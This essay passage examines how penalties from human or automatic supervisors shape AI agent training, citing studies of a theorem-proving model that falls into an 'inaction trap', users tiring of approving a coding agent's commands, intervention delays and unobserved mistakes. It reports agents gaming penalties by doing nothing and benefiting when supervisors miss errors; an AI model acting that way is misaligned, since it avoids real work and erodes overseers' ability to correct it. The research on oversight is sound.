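Even if the supervisor catches every mistake, an agent can reduce its penalty by attempting less and so making fewer mistakes. Suppose a robot makes 50 attempts an hour and gets 20% of them wrong. If the supervisor catches 80% of its 10 mistakes, the penalty is 8. With five attempts an hour and the same error rate, the penalty is 0.8, and with no attempts it is 0.

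In July 2026, Li and Shi tested an extreme version of this in *RLVP*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to prove theorems in Lean, which checks each step of a proof automatically. They compared five training signals, with three runs for each. One signal only penalised steps that produced an error, and gave no reward for progress or a finished proof. With this signal, the model's success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Lean detected every error, but the easiest way to avoid errors was to stop attempting proofs, which Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. This is similar to the lander's solution of staying away from the ground.

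The three signals without a penalty kept the model working in every run. With a reward for progress added to the penalty, two runs collapsed and the third reached 100% success. Li and Shi caution that results at this scale vary a lot, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

The experiment does not show that every takeover penalty leads to inaction. Lean flagged only errors, while the operator in RLIF's peg experiment also intervened when progress was slow. The model also had no human corrections to learn from.

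Penalties worked much better alongside a reward for the outcome. On a benchmark of computer administration tasks, Li and Shi penalised harmful commands and also rewarded success. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode with the success reward alone to 0.66 with both, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13, so the model was not avoiding violations by doing nothing. But it completed only about a tenth of the tasks under either scheme, so the result is weak evidence about more capable agents.

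The rules used for the penalty also have to suit the task. In a simulated airline customer-service job, a model penalised for breaking generic procedural rules stopped making risky tool calls altogether within a few rounds of training. Rules based on the airline's policies prevented this, but on average they did no better than rewarding the outcome alone.

### When the supervisor changes

The penalty can also fall while the agent's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence from a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused a coding agent's commands. The experimenters replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

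If each refusal had carried a penalty, the expected penalty for the same command would have dropped by about 70% over a long session. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But its usage data support this finding, since users approve 97% of permission requests.

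Interruptions can also rise as users gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which experienced users let the agent work without individual approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching for problems instead of approving every action, or giving the agent harder tasks. A rise in interruptions doesn't prove that an agent has become worse.

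Delay in taking over also affects the penalty, though reaction time is only a small part of that delay. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that test drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to retake control when automated driving disengaged. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, 92% of the penalty still reaches the original mistake after a delay of eight steps. Deciding whether to intervene can take much longer. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped, and one operator with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall. After 15 seconds, or 150 steps, only 22% of the penalty reaches the mistake. If the robot frees itself before the operator intervenes, it isn't penalised at all.

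In the driving experiments in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, the human expert sometimes failed to react in time, sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. The method also assumes that experts tolerate larger errors as they come to trust a policy, but the experiments did not measure whether they do.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested a similar idea with 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm that placed shapes into matching holes and would have succeeded without help in either 25% or 75% of trials. People believed that the robot was learning from them, although the researchers had planned its movements in advance. The researchers report that people missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures and 2.8% of the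 good one's. They had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot. People also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the good robot's successful attempts, compared with 2.0% of the poor one's.

However, these figures conflict with another result in the same paper. The paper reports that failures made up 4.1% of uncorrected trials with the poor robot and 7.1% with the good one. In 100 trials, the poor robot would fail 75 times, so people would miss about 8.5 failures and leave about 24.5 successes alone. Failures would then make up 26% of the uncorrected trials, not 4.1%. The same calculation for the good robot gives 1%, not 7.1%. Swapping the two robots' error rates for missed and needless corrections gives 8.5% for the poor robot and 3.7% for the good one. These values are close to the reported pair in reverse order, so the robots' labels may be swapped throughout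 the paper. If so, the data would support the original expectation about trust. The study suggests that a robot's competence affects how people supervise it, but the direction of the effect is uncertain.

An older experiment provides clearer evidence of shifting standards. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by rating its steps from −50 to 50. In the last of three rounds, every dog took the same mediocre route. People gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, but −10.8 if it had behaved well. If a supervisor's standards rise in this way, the penalty may also stay the same while the agent's behaviour improves.

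### Turning each exploit into a new penalty

A persistent supervisor can respond to an exploit by penalising it. Jackson and colleagues argue that each attempt to exploit the reward "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. For example, Saunders and colleagues quickly repaired the Road Runner blocker.

In both cases, the developers had a measurement that didn't depend on the penalty. The game counted deaths that the blocker had missed, and Cursor tracked how often its model edited code. If takeovers are the only measurement, a drop in the penalty looks like success and gives nobody a reason to investigate. Jackson and colleagues also limit their argument to cases where the reward captures what users want, and an exploit casts doubt on whether it does.

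Reviewing a random sample of recordings, including stretches without a takeover, can show whether the supervisor is missing mistakes. If careful reviewers find ten mistakes in an hour of recordings and the supervisor caught three of them, the catch rate is 30%, and a low penalty is poor evidence that the behaviour has improved. Anthropic measured the catch rate directly with its planted commands. Both approaches require someone who can recognise the mistakes, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study often could not do so in the time they had.

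The reply also assumes that any harm done before the repair is tolerable. A programmer can undo a bad edit, but a car's first unnoticed mistake may injure someone. And if the agent gets no reward for doing the task, each new penalty gives it another reason to do nothing.

An automatic judge would avoid the problem of fatigue, but it can fail in other ways. Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a language model that judged its own behaviour, using both only to apply penalties. The model caught every violation in their test, but about 6% of the violations it flagged were false alarms. Training with the model's judgements gave a 0% success rate and 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 33% and 0.38 for the rule. Catching every violation was clearly not enough for training to succeed, though the comparison with the rule is rough because the rule's success rate varied widely across three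 runs.

The supervisor may never see some mistakes. RLIF gives a step without a takeover the same reward whether the supervisor approved of it or was looking away. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the task stays the same when the supervisor leaves, but the reward becomes unknown instead of 0. After enough attempts, the agent assumes the worst about an action whose reward it can never observe, and avoids it. To use this approach, a takeover method would have to record when the supervisor was watching. Even then, the reward may never be observable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls this case "hopeless", because the agent cannot learn from more training whether its behaviour is good.
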